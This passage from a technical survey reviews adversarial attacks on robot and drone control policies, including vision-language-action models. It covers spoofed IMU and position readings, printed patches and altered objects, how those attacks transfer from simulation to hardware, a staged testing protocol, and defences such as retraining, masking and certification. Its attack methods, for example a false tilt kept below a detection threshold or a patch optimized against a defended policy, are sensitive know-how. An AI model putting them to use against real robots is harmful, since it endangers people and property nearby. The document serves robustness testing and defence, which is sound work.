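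In a second simulator, Jung and colleagues shifted the position given to the policy by 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds, about the rate PX4 had accepted. The drone flew into an obstacle in both of the layouts they present, although its depth image was correct. They think position has a strong influence because it enters the network near the output. But the policy may also never have been trained on images and positions that contradict each other. Varying the position while keeping the image fixed would at least measure the position's influence. The researchers report no success rate over repeated flights and never ran the autopilot and the policy together.

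In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested simulated drones with errors in one of five sensors at a time. Drones flown by an ordinary reinforcement learning policy crashed every time under attacks on satellite positioning and the gyroscope. With the hardened policy, which uses a history of readings to compensate for false ones, drones succeeded in about 88 percent of flights on average and never crashed. A policy trained against a learned adversary did almost as well, with a success rate of 83 percent.

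The difference was much larger when the attack affected a sensor that had been reliable during training. After training with false satellite positions only, the adversarially trained policy never succeeded under a gyroscope attack, while the hardened policy succeeded 60 percent of the time. Testing a policy only on the attacks used in training can therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) found that such training can even lower a policy's success rate. When they gave simulated drones a constant position error, several policies hardened against other disturbances reached their destination less often than an ordinary policy. The best of these hardened policies succeeded in about 20 to 24 percent of flights, compared with 99 to 100 percent for the researchers'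 own method.

The researchers never trained that method on satellite spoofing, but they appear to have chosen its final version partly by its performance under a constant spoofing error, so the test was not entirely new to it. A flight also counted as successful if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it passed dangerously close to an obstacle.

### Learned walking with a false sense of tilt

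A walking robot has less time to recover from an error than a drone drifting slowly off course. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a four-legged robot whose reinforcement-learning policy had helped win a competition in underground environments. They trained a second policy to make the robot fall by adding errors to its estimated orientation and changing its speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second.

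The attack made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality, when orientation errors could reach 3 degrees, but not when they were limited to 2 degrees. The larger limit was realistic, since the robot's ordinary estimation errors reached almost 3 degrees indoors. In simulation, orientation errors alone did not make the robot fall. The attacker also had to control the commands or, in another test, push the robot's feet.

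The timing of a disturbance matters as well as its size. In a separate simulated test on a simpler policy, none of four standard pushing tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. A learned sequence of pushes, no stronger than the standard ones, always did. Testing with random motion-sensor errors may likewise miss a weakness that a timed sequence of errors would expose. After Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with their attacks, it withstood newly trained attacks with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, including on the real robot.

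Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, had AI coding agents write programs to attack and defend a simulated humanoid robot. One attack sent false IMU messages that gradually increased the reported tilt, and the robot fell. The defence rejected large tilts but accepted the smaller values that came first. When the defending agent lowered the limit from about 20 degrees to 13, the robot completed two of three walks. A later attack kept its false rotation readings below the defence's threshold.

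A policy can also do without an IMU. The humanoid in *Blind Dexterity* (2026) kept its balance and recovered from pushes using only measurements from its joints. This removes one target for an attacker, but the policy was less robust than a version with an IMU.

### Software errors and physical signals

None of these tests on learned controllers used a physical signal to falsify a reading.

| Study | What received the false data | How the researchers introduced it | Where they tested it |
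|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Camera gimbal | Sound | Simulation and commercial drone |
| Jung and colleagues | Autopilot and navigation policy, separately | Software | Simulation |
| Dash and colleagues | Flight policy | Software | Simulation |
| Panda and colleagues | Navigation policy | Software | Simulation |
| Shi and colleagues | Walking policy | Software, with hostile commands | Simulation and real robot |
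| Benaharon and colleagues | Walking robot's control software | False software messages | Simulation |

Shi and colleagues' test on a real robot shows that its policy can't handle certain errors, but not that an attacker could produce them with sound. A false gyroscope reading first passes through software that estimates the robot's tilt. This software typically uses the accelerometer's measurement of gravity to correct the gyroscope. If b is a steady false rotation rate and the correction has a time constant τ, the tilt error e follows

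de/dt = b − e / τ

and settles at b · τ. With τ = 2 seconds, a false rate of 1 degree per second produces an error of 2 degrees, and a rate of 1.5 degrees per second produces 3. With τ = 0.5 seconds, the second rate produces only 0.75 degrees.

Even a steady error of 3 degrees might not topple the robot, because the learned attack varied its errors over time. Shi and colleagues allowed the error to grow from zero to 3 degrees in 0.2 seconds, which would take a false rotation rate of at least 15 degrees per second. To judge whether sound could carry out such an attack, a tester would have to measure the errors that sound causes in the robot's particular sensor, pass them through the robot's estimation software, and run the policy on the result. An attack that also needs hostile commands would require a separate way to send them.

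## Whether attacks found in simulation work on real machines

Like false motion readings, a printed pattern that makes a simulated robot fail may affect a real one less, or not at all. The printer and camera may degrade the pattern, the policy may respond to the real image much as it would without the pattern, or the robot may finish its task despite some wrong commands. A failure rate measured on a real robot does not distinguish between these possibilities, and it includes failures that would have happened without an attack.

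### The pattern, the action and the task

To check whether a pattern survives printing, a tester photographs it with the robot's camera and compares the photographs with the simulator's images from the same positions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes printed patches that still misled object detectors when researchers photographed them and placed them in real scenes. This is good evidence that the patterns survived printing, but no car acted on the detectors' output.

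The tester can check whether the pattern still changes the action by running the policy on real camera images with the motors off. The comparison needs images taken from the same positions with the optimized pattern, with an unoptimized print, and with neither.

Only a test on a moving robot can show whether the task fails. The test also needs a baseline success rate for the same robot on the same task with nothing added to the scene, because a policy that nearly always succeeds in simulation may often fail on hardware without any attack. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference in how well a policy does the performance gap, and distinguishes it from the reality gap, which is the differences between the simulated and real environments.

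Suppose a robot fails 60 percent of its runs under attack. If F_attack and F_clean are the failure rates with and without the attack, the share of otherwise successful runs that the attack spoiled is

(F_attack − F_clean) / (1 − F_clean)

When the failure rate without the attack was 5 percent, the attack spoiled 58 percent of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 33 percent when that rate was 40 percent.

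*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) is a good model for such a test, although its attack corrupts the object shapes used in training rather than the robot's observations. The researchers ran a normal and a poisoned policy on the same arm, with 60 trials for each combination of policy and object, 360 in total. They measured the attack's effect as the difference between the two success rates. An error of a centimetre can spoil a grasp without any attack, so the poisoned policy's failures alone would have proved little.

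### A solid object and a flat patch

Lee and colleagues used their altered mustard bottle against a policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In simulation, the policy had to guide a gripper to a soup can with the bottle in the same scene.

The bottle's colours had to work from 25 to 80 centimetres away, and a change that strengthens the attack at one distance can weaken it at another. The researchers optimized the colours in five stages, moving from mostly distant starting positions to mostly close ones. If their sampling covered the whole range, the average starting distance fell from about 72 centimetres in the first stage to 33 in the last. The early stages produced large shapes visible from a distance, and the later ones added detail to them. In the reverse order, the distant views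 blurred detail the optimizer had already found.

With this coarse-to-fine method, the policy failed in 81.8 percent of simulated runs, compared with 75.4 percent when the optimizer sampled all distances throughout and 69.4 percent with the reverse order. The order of the stages therefore helped, but the attacker's goal mattered far more. When the optimizer only tried to disturb the arm's normal movement, without drawing it towards the bottle, the failure rate was 15.2 percent.

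Starting distance also had a large effect. The coarse-to-fine texture caused failure in 65.6 percent of runs that began 25 to 36 centimetres from the bottle and 97.6 percent of those that began 69 to 80 centimetres away. A farther start probably gave the arm more time to go wrong.

The researchers optimized the top of a thin box in the same way to test the advantage of a solid object. They measured the viewing angle from a line perpendicular to the patch, so at 80 degrees the patch fills only 17 percent of the area it would fill face on. The table gives percentages of simulated runs.

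| Viewing angle | Failed, flat patch | Failed, solid object | Reached the flat patch | Reached the solid object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77 | 79 | 73 | 78 |
| 30–40° | 65 | 74 | 46.4 | 64 |
| 60–70° | 48.8 | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| 70–90° | 44.2 | 56.6 | 10.6 | 34.2 |

The advantage is much clearer in the last two columns. At the steepest angles, the policy failed in 44.2 percent of runs with the flat patch but reached the patch in only 10.6 percent, so about three-quarters of the failures ended somewhere else. Every run started from a position where the policy could succeed without the attack. Testing a plain box in the same place would show whether those failures depended on the pattern or just on an unfamiliar object being there.

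### The trials on a Fetch robot

Lee and colleagues then printed altered cubes and cylinders and tested them with a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. The target was a soup can in setting A and a cube in setting B. They ran 30 trials for each combination of setting and altered object, covering five starting arm positions and six object arrangements. They counted the gripper as having reached an object if it came within 10 centimetres of it and no other object was closer.

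With so few trials, the true failure rate could differ considerably from the measured one. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for it:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 22 failures in 30 trials, p is 0.733. The part in square brackets is 0.797 ± 0.171, and dividing by 1.128 gives a range from 56 to 86 percent.

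| Setting and altered object | Failed in simulation (%) | Failed on the robot | 95% interval (%) | Reached the altered object on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 80.6 | 22 of 30 | 56–86 | 18 of 30 |
| A, cylinder | 84.6 | 23 of 30 | 59–88 | 22 of 30 |
| B, cube | 83.0 | 18 of 30 | 42–75 | 15 of 30 |
| B, cylinder | 85.4 | 19 of 30 | 46–78 | 16 of 30 |

In setting A, both intervals contain the simulated rate, so the results are compatible with no loss of attack strength or a loss of about 25 percentage points. In setting B, both intervals exclude the simulated rate, which is good evidence that failures were less common on the real robot than in simulation. The intervals are only approximate because the trials reused a small set of positions and were not independent random samples.

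The paper does not report how often the Fetch robot succeeded without an altered object, so we can't calculate how many failures the attack caused. Comparing the hardware results with the simulation is also harder because the simulated runs began only where the policy could succeed, while the real robot may have failed from some of its starting positions anyway. The lowest failure rate in any hardware test with an altered object was 50 percent. If the objects never helped the robot, its failure rate without an attack under those conditions was probably not much above 50 percent, but a rate that high could still account for most of the failures in setting B.

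The gripper's final position is better evidence. In 71 of the 82 failures, the gripper reached the altered object. A badly calibrated arm would also miss its target, but it would be unlikely to reach the altered object so often.

The trials did not include a plain copy of each altered object. The altered cylinder had roughly the shape of the soup can in setting A, and the altered cube had the shape of the target in setting B, so the policy might have confused them even without the optimized colours. Shape can't easily explain all the results, since the gripper also reached the cube in 18 of 30 trials when it was supposed to find a can.

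The researchers also varied the conditions on the real robot. Under five levels of steady light, the robot failed 67 to 73 percent of runs in setting A and 60 to 67 percent in setting B. Under changing light from an LED monitor, it failed 50 percent in both settings. When something covered 40 to 70 percent of the altered object, it failed 57 percent in setting A and 50 percent in setting B. The attack seems to tolerate changes in the level of steady light quite well, perhaps because the researchers had varied the lighting during optimization. But without runs under each condition that leave out the attack, a change in the failure rate could reflect the condition's effect on the policy itself as well as on the attack.

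### What the clean baseline reveals

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* reports clean success rates on hardware. Its attacker places a textured sphere with a three-centimetre radius in view of a two-armed robot controlled by π0 or by RDT, another VLA. The researchers optimized the texture in simulation without using the models' weights, then 3D-printed the sphere. The table gives average success rates for the five tasks they also tested on the real robot.

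| Model and test | No sphere (%) | With sphere (%) | Drop (points) | Share of successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulation | 58.0 | 26.6 | 31.4 | 54 |
| RDT, real robot | 43.2 | 17.6 | 25.6 | 59 |
| π0, simulation | 75.8 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 51 |
| π0, real robot | 60.2 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 53 |

The paper reports that about 82 percent of the attack's effect transferred to the real robot, a figure it gets by dividing the drop in success rate on the robot by the drop in simulation. But the real robot succeeded less often than the simulated one even without the attack, and the attack eliminated a slightly larger share of its successes. The drop in percentage points is the better measure for estimating how many extra failures to expect, while the share of successes lost is better for judging whether the attack itself grew weaker on hardware.

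The transfer rates are also surprisingly regular, always between 79 and 84 percent across ten combinations of model and task. If each condition had 50 runs, chance alone would often shift a drop of about 30 points by 9 points either way, so the transfer rates should vary much more. Such a narrow range would normally require a very large number of trials, and the paper doesn't state the number. It also reports no test with a plain sphere.

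### Real cameras and wrong actions

Some hardware tests measure whether an attack changes the robot's action, but not whether it makes the robot fail its task. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) attacked a small Anki Vector robot that could go forward, turn left or turn right. Its policy had learned with the DQN algorithm to keep moving without hitting anything. They chose the action that the policy rated worst for a camera image, optimized a patch to make the policy choose that action, and printed the patch. As in EOT, they varied the patch's position, brightness, contrast and rotation during optimization.

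The tests covered 50 viewing angles from −60 to 60 degrees. With the patch directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded in 55 percent of tests when the attacker had the policy's weights and 50 percent when the attacker could only query it. Mounting the patch slightly to the left cut these rates to 33 and 29 percent.

A robot choosing at random among its three possible actions would pick the attacker's action a third of the time. The policy may also have chosen that action from some viewing angles without any patch. The paper gives no rates for the scene without a patch or with a printed random pattern, so the results with the patch off to one side are weak evidence that it controlled the robot. The results with the patch in front are more convincing, but they don't show how often the robot would have hit something during a whole drive.

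Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines onto a track in front of a small car. The car's network was trained on labelled track images to predict the point to steer towards. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. Steering deviation averaged 0.274 on the car's steering scale during the attack and 0.018 without it. Based on ten trials and the reported spread, the 95 percent interval for the attacked average is about 0.18 to 0.36, well above the baseline.

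The study's other attacks altered the image, the commands or the timing inside the car's software, so they required access that a projector doesn't need. One that changed the image tensor produced almost the same average deviation, 0.272. The researchers never printed that perturbation, so the result doesn't show that a printed version would work.

The projected lines are a different kind of evidence from the bottle because nobody optimized them in simulation. They looked like lane markings, and the network treated them as lane markings. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure lane departures or collisions. Their design includes sham trials that follow the same procedure without an attack. For a projector, a useful sham would be plain light of the same brightness.

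Success against one commercial car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, and called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks on commercial cars and reported at the 2025 NDSS security conference that some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but few worked on others.

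### Failures that a simulator misses

Researchers usually test only their strongest simulated patterns on the real robot, which can confirm predicted failures but can't reveal failures the simulator missed. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) used a real rover that follows a taped track with a network trained on recorded driving. They tested it with 30 noise patterns that had made the simulated rover leave the track and 30 that had not, adding them to the camera image in software rather than printing them.

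The simulator's precision was 0.95, so almost all the failures it predicted also happened on the real rover. Its recall was 0.67, meaning it predicted only two-thirds of the failures that occurred. With 30 patterns in each group, these figures imply that about 14 of the patterns that seemed harmless in simulation made the real rover leave the track.

Some of those 14 failures may have had other causes. Sohail and colleagues kept the battery above 12 volts and required two clean laps after every recharge or reconnection, which helps to rule out a faulty rover. But they ran each pattern only once, and a few clean laps are not enough to measure a failure rate precisely. They also defined failure differently in the two tests. In simulation, failure was based on the rover's distance from the centre line, while on the real track both front wheels had to cross the line and the line had to disappear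 from view.

Recall also depends on the mix of patterns. In the full simulated set, typically about 70 percent of patterns caused failure, rather than half, so with the same error rates recall would be about 0.83. Nearly half of the patterns that seemed harmless in simulation caused failure on hardware, which is the more useful figure for a tester.

A simulator can also help rank patterns. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which measures whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. A tester can calculate it for attacks by comparing each pattern's simulated and real failure rates. The coefficient is −0.21 for the four Fetch conditions, but their simulated failure rates differed by less than five percentage points, so the simulation gave little basis for ranking them. Sohail and colleagues found a correlation of 0.617 between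 the times at which the simulated and real rovers left the track.

### Why attacks weaken or persist

Aljalbout and colleagues explain that fast simulators often omit lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion that appears when a camera reads out its rows one after another. Like a printer's colour errors, these effects matter most for a pattern that depends on fine detail or exact colours. The tests under steady light suggest that an attacker can prepare for some of them.

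A pattern also has to stay in the cameras' view. In simulation, the textured sphere cut RDT's success by 32.3 points when all three cameras could see it, but by 15.8 points when only one could. On a crowded workbench, the robot's arm or another object may hide the pattern.

Smoothing a robot's motion can weaken an attack even if the policy's output is wrong. *When Robots Obey the Patch* names smoothing and mechanical redundancy as reasons why physical attacks are harder. However, it seems to be explaining a difference between patches optimized on simulated recordings and patches optimized on real ones, which the researchers compared in simulation, without a real arm that could smooth the motion. It is still plausible that smoothing weakens attacks on real robots, since many have filters and speed limits in their motor controllers. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, general simulators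 leave these out because they depend on the manufacturer.

A simple filter shows which attacks would suffer. Let e_t be the error in the policy's command at step t and y_t the error that reaches the motors:

y_t = (1 − a) · y_(t−1) + a · e_t

With a = 0.2, smoothing eventually lets a steady error through at full strength, but it shrinks an error that reverses direction at every step to 0.2 / 1.8, or 11 percent, of its original size. The altered bottle pulls the arm steadily in one direction, so smoothing should do little to stop it. The sphere's optimization partly rewards rapid changes of direction, and a real arm might absorb some of these changes. In simulation, RDT's success fell by 32.3 points with this part of the objective and by 25.7 points without it, so most of the effect did not depend on it.

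An attack found in simulation can work on a real robot because both run the same network. If the real camera image is close enough to the simulated one, the network will produce a similar wrong action. The effect can then grow, because an altered object fills more of the wrist camera's view as the arm moves towards it. Real robots may also have less margin for error, as their lower clean success rates in the sphere tests suggest, so a small disturbance could make more runs fail.

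### A staged test

A tester can move from the simulator to the robot in stages, so that a weak result on hardware has a known cause.

1. Render the pattern with the simulator's standard renderer and run the complete task with the pattern, with a plain object of the same shape and size, and with neither. Use scenes that played no part in the optimization.
2. Print the pattern and a control. Photograph both with the robot's camera, using its normal exposure settings, at the distances, angles and light levels planned for the test. Compare each photograph with a rendering from the same position. If the large shapes or main colours differ, correct the simulation or the print before going on.
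3. Run the policy on the photographs with the motors off. Compare the change in action with the change that the simulator predicted. If the photographs look right but the action barely changes, the pattern depended on something that the renderer got wrong.
4. Send the recorded action errors to the robot's controller at low speed, with no pattern in view and an emergency stop within reach. This shows how much of the error the filters and speed limits absorb.
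5. Measure the clean success rate on hardware from every planned starting position. If the robot often fails without an attack, improve the policy or choose an easier task, because too few successful runs will remain to reveal the attack's effect.
6. Choose the number of trials in advance. A measured failure rate of 60 percent has an interval of 42 to 75 percent with 30 trials, and 50 to 69 percent with 100.
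7. Run the clean, control and attack trials in random order, so that a falling battery or changing daylight affects all three equally. Use the same definition of failure as in the simulator, and record where the robot ended up as well as whether it failed.
8. Include some patterns that did little harm in simulation. If they cause failures that the control does not, the simulator is missing a weakness, and a good simulated result can't clear the robot for use.
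9. Change one condition at a time, such as the light, the viewing angle or the amount of smoothing, and repeat the clean and control trials under each. Report the drop in percentage points and the share of successful runs lost, with the number of trials behind every rate.

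## Defending policies against patches and altered objects

Developers can defend a robot by retraining its policy, masking the adversarial pattern, moving the camera to a better viewpoint or making the controller more cautious. These defences supplement any existing rules and controllers that overrule wrong predictions. Several of these defences work well against existing patches, but an attacker who obtains the defended policy can optimize a new patch against it. A good test therefore includes an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

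### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced a patch attack called EDPA and a defence against it. EDPA needs only the weights of a VLA's encoders. It optimizes a patch to change the visual encoder's description of each part of the image, and to change how closely those descriptions match the words of the instruction. The defence trains the visual encoder further by minimizing

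½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E the retrained one, v a clean image and δ the patch. The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images the same, and the second makes its output on patched images resemble the original output without the patch. The program improves the patch throughout training and replaces it with a random pattern every 1,000 steps, so the encoder meets many different patches.

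The table gives OpenVLA's average failure rates on the four LIBERO suites. UADA is the 2024 patch aimed at the whole action, and UPA is the 2024 patch aimed at the three position values.

| Patch | Original encoder (%) | Retrained encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |

Retraining removed almost all the harm from random noise, and it helped against UPA and UADA even though it used only EDPA patches. The robot still failed most of its runs under attack. On the Long suite, it failed 91.2 percent of runs with an EDPA patch and 49.0 percent without one. The defence adds no delay because it changes only the encoder's weights. Xu and colleagues do not report testing patches optimized against the retrained encoder, so these rates may make the defence look better than it is.

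### Reusing a defence from other tasks

Developers would normally have to repeat this training for every policy they specialize for new tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, instead copied the change in weights from one policy to another. If θ_i are a policy's encoder weights and θ_i^R its weights after retraining, the defence update is

Δ_i = θ_i^R − θ_i

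Adding this update to another policy's encoder takes no further training, but both encoders must have the same design and the same starting weights. To combine M updates, the method calculates their average Δ̄ and rescales it to the average length of the original updates:

Δ_new = (r / ‖Δ̄‖) · Δ̄

r = (1/M) · Σ_i ‖Δ_i‖

The rescaling is needed because updates that point in different directions partly cancel out when averaged. For example, the average of two arrows of length 10 at right angles has a length of only 7.1. The updates from the Spatial and Object suites were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.09. Their average had a length of 7.8, compared with 10.6 for a typical single update, so the researchers multiplied it by 1.35.

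They added the result to OpenVLA-OFT policies for the Goal and Long suites, which were not used to produce the updates, and put patches in both cameras' images. The table gives success rates from 500 simulated runs per condition. The attacker optimized the "old" patches against the original policy and the "new" ones against the policy under test, with 50,000 steps for each.

| Encoder | Goal, no patch | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, no patch | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
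|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Spatial update alone | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Plain average | 94.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Rescaled average | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Retrained on the same suite | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

Rescaling helped a great deal, but doubling the average reduced success with the old patches to 74.2 percent on Goal and 54.4 percent on Long, and also hurt clean performance. The new patches were much more harmful on Long, where they nearly halved the success rate of the policy retrained on that suite. A tester who used only the old patches would have greatly overestimated both defences.

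How well the defence works also depends on which attack the original training used. On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, updates trained on EDPA gave 59.2 percent success against EDPA but only 2.0 percent against AGSD, a patch attack guided by the model's attention. Retraining directly on the Goal suite gave only 2.8 percent against AGSD. Updates from another training method, SARF, gave 72.4 percent against EDPA and 71.8 percent against AGSD. However, SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier paper, so AGSD was probably not a new attack for SARF.

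The researchers also tested π0 on a PiPER tabletop arm with printed EDPA patches. The table gives success rates over 100 trials for each task and condition. Each transferred defence came from two other tasks.

| Task | No patch, original | Patch, original | Patch, one update | Patch, combined updates | Patch, retrained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82 | 29 | 35 | 55 | 59 |
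| Open a drawer | 70 | 22 | 28 | 47 | 50 |
| Stack a cube | 64 | 18 | 25 | 41 | 43 |
| Long task | 56 | 12 | 22 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 68.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

The combined updates recovered 25.5 of the 47.7 points lost to the patch, far too large a gain to attribute to chance. A single update recovered only about 7 points. In simulation, a single update protected π0 almost as well as the combined updates on Goal tasks, with success rates of 85.6 and 89.8 percent respectively.

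The hardware results don't include the defended policies' success rates without a patch. In simulation, the transferred defence lowered π0's clean success on Long from 81.0 to 75.8 percent, so it may cause a similar drop on the real arm. The researchers also report no hardware trials with an ordinary print or with patches optimized against the defended policy.

### Finding and masking a patch

Many older defences detect unusual regions and smooth or repaint them. LGS searches for abrupt changes in brightness, and Jedi searches for areas where the pixel values are especially disordered. A patch that looks like an ordinary object may have neither property.

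Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, check the image against the robot's joint readings. They found that patches that work across many tasks tend either to create features resembling a robot arm or to suppress the features of the real arm. Their program uses the joint readings, the arm's shape and the camera's calibration to calculate where the arm should appear. It then scores how closely the encoder's features in each part of the image resemble those of an arm, and turns the scores into weights q_k that add up to 1. The mismatch is

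D = √(Σ_k q_k · d_k²)

where d_k is the distance from part k to the nearest part that should show the arm. If 90 percent of the weight is on the arm and 10 percent is on a patch 100 pixels away, D is about 32 pixels. When D exceeds a threshold, the program uses gradients to find the parts outside the arm that contribute most. It hides more and more of them from the encoder's attention until D is low enough or it reaches a limit.

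In simulation, seven kinds of patch cut OpenVLA's average success rate to 5 percent or less, and the defence raised it to 60–65 percent. Without a patch, the success rate was 68 percent with or without the defence. The defence also detected an attack that added a picture of a second robot arm, which Jedi and LGS detected no better than chance. On a real WidowX arm, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The researchers report no hardware trials that used the defence without a patch.

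Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite. One kept the arm's features intact, and the other directly reduced D. Patches that satisfied either condition well did little more harm than random noise, which is good evidence that this kind of patch needs to disturb the arm's features. But an attack could mislead the policy about the cup it has to grasp without affecting those features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they tested no textured objects. They call the method lightweight, but in the main paper they don't report how much delay the gradient step adds, and that step has to process several noisy copies of the image.

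Detecting a patch does not by itself restore the correct action. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found a feature in VLAs that became active when a patch appeared, and subtracted it whenever a simple detector found a patch. On π0.5, the detector caught more than 81 percent of patched frames, with false alarms on less than 1 percent of clean ones. When the patch appeared ten times per run, the defence raised the success rate only from 26.0 to 32.4 percent. Perfect detection gave a lower rate, 29.2 percent, so differences of a few points in this test may be due to chance.

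Suppressing the feature all the time cut π0.5's success rate without attacks from 54.4 to 35.2 percent, so the feature evidently also contributes to normal behaviour. Horiba and colleagues left tests on unfamiliar attacks and real robots to future work.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size. PatchCleanser, published in 2022 for image classifiers, uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. It compares the labels the classifier gives under single masks and pairs of masks. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair, no patch of the permitted size can change the final label.

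Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and high, the patch can be up to 38 pixels wide, and each mask is 75 pixels wide. Neighbouring masks can start at most 75 − 38 + 1 = 38 pixels apart, so the program needs five positions in each direction, or 25 masks.

The proof applies to one image and one label. A robot's movements are continuous and rarely match exactly under different masks, so a certificate for them has to allow small differences. These differences change the next camera images and can add up over a run, as the steering errors did on the dirty road. The patch must also stay within the size limit in every image, even as the camera gets closer. Every decision in the run has to pass too. If each of 50 decisions had an independent 99 percent chance of passing, only 61 percent of runs would pass throughout.

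In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) extended the method to whole runs. Their program calculates an action under one mask, adds each of the other masks in turn, and accepts the action only if none of them changes it by more than a tolerance. One of the added masks hides the patch completely, so an accepted action must be close to one calculated without the patch. If every action in a run is accepted, this holds for the whole run. Even then, the robot is guaranteed to complete its task only if every run that stays within the tolerances would succeed, which a sample of test runs can't prove.

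With this defence, four VLAs completed 84 to 94 percent of tasks under simulated patch attacks, and 62 to 94 percent of runs were both successful and certified. With textured objects, overall success ranged from 70 to 95 percent, but OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT completed only 37 and 40 percent of the Long tasks. A real Piper arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with one, and 6 of 10 with both the patch and the defence. The gain of two successes could easily be due to chance, and only three of the six successes with the defence were certified.

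Lu and colleagues measured the certified rates only with particular patches and textures. A patch designed to make the checks fail could lower these rates, and when they fail, the robot carries out an uncertified action. The tolerance is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues set it so that about half of new clean runs should pass, yet at least 94 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's runs passed under patch attack, probably because the runs used to set the tolerance were not representative of the tests.

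The 38-pixel limit used in one set of tests would not cover the 50-pixel patches common in attacks on VLAs. Raising the limit lowered both the success rate and the certified rate. The method is also slow. With 25 masks, each decision requires at least 27 runs of the policy, and up to 651 if many checks fail late. Doing these runs in parallel would reduce the delay but not the amount of computation.

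### Moving to get a better view

A robot can also look at a suspicious object from somewhere else. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained one network to recognize the scene from all the views so far and another to choose the next camera movement. The best movement is the one that reduces uncertainty most:

H(y | b_(t−1)) − H(y | b_(t−1), o_t)

Here y is the correct label, b_(t−1) is the network's record of earlier views, o_t is the new view, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two labels are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If a side view then makes one of them 90 percent likely, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

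Wu and colleagues report that, in tests on face recognition and object detection, the defence reduced the success of unfamiliar attacks by 95 percent on average without lowering accuracy on clean scenes. This is a relative reduction, so an attack that had worked 80 percent of the time would work 4 percent of the time.

Choosing each movement for its immediate benefit can make the camera return to viewpoints it has already tried. In the successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to plan over several movements, and no longer need a simulator that supplies gradients. They again report a 95 percent reduction, and good results against adaptive attacks. Their tests added 3D object classification and object detection for driving.

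Both studies focused on recognition rather than on whether a robot completed a task. Another view doesn't help much against a pattern that works from almost everywhere, such as the patch that hid a television in 98.3 percent of views. Looking around also takes time. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second and can't leave its lane for a better angle. A robot arm has more freedom to move, but an attacker might design a pattern to mislead the network that chooses the movements.

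### Steering cautiously when the lane is uncertain

A controller can limit the harm from a wrong prediction if the software knows that the prediction is unreliable. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped as the car approached a dirty road patch. When the confidence falls below a threshold, their system runs a second network 20 times with different parts randomly switched off. The more the results vary, the less certain the lane position is. The system combines this variation with the network's own estimate of noise in the data, and uses the total to draw more cautious lane boundaries. The new path is

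path = (1 − c) · p_cautious + c · p_OpenPilot

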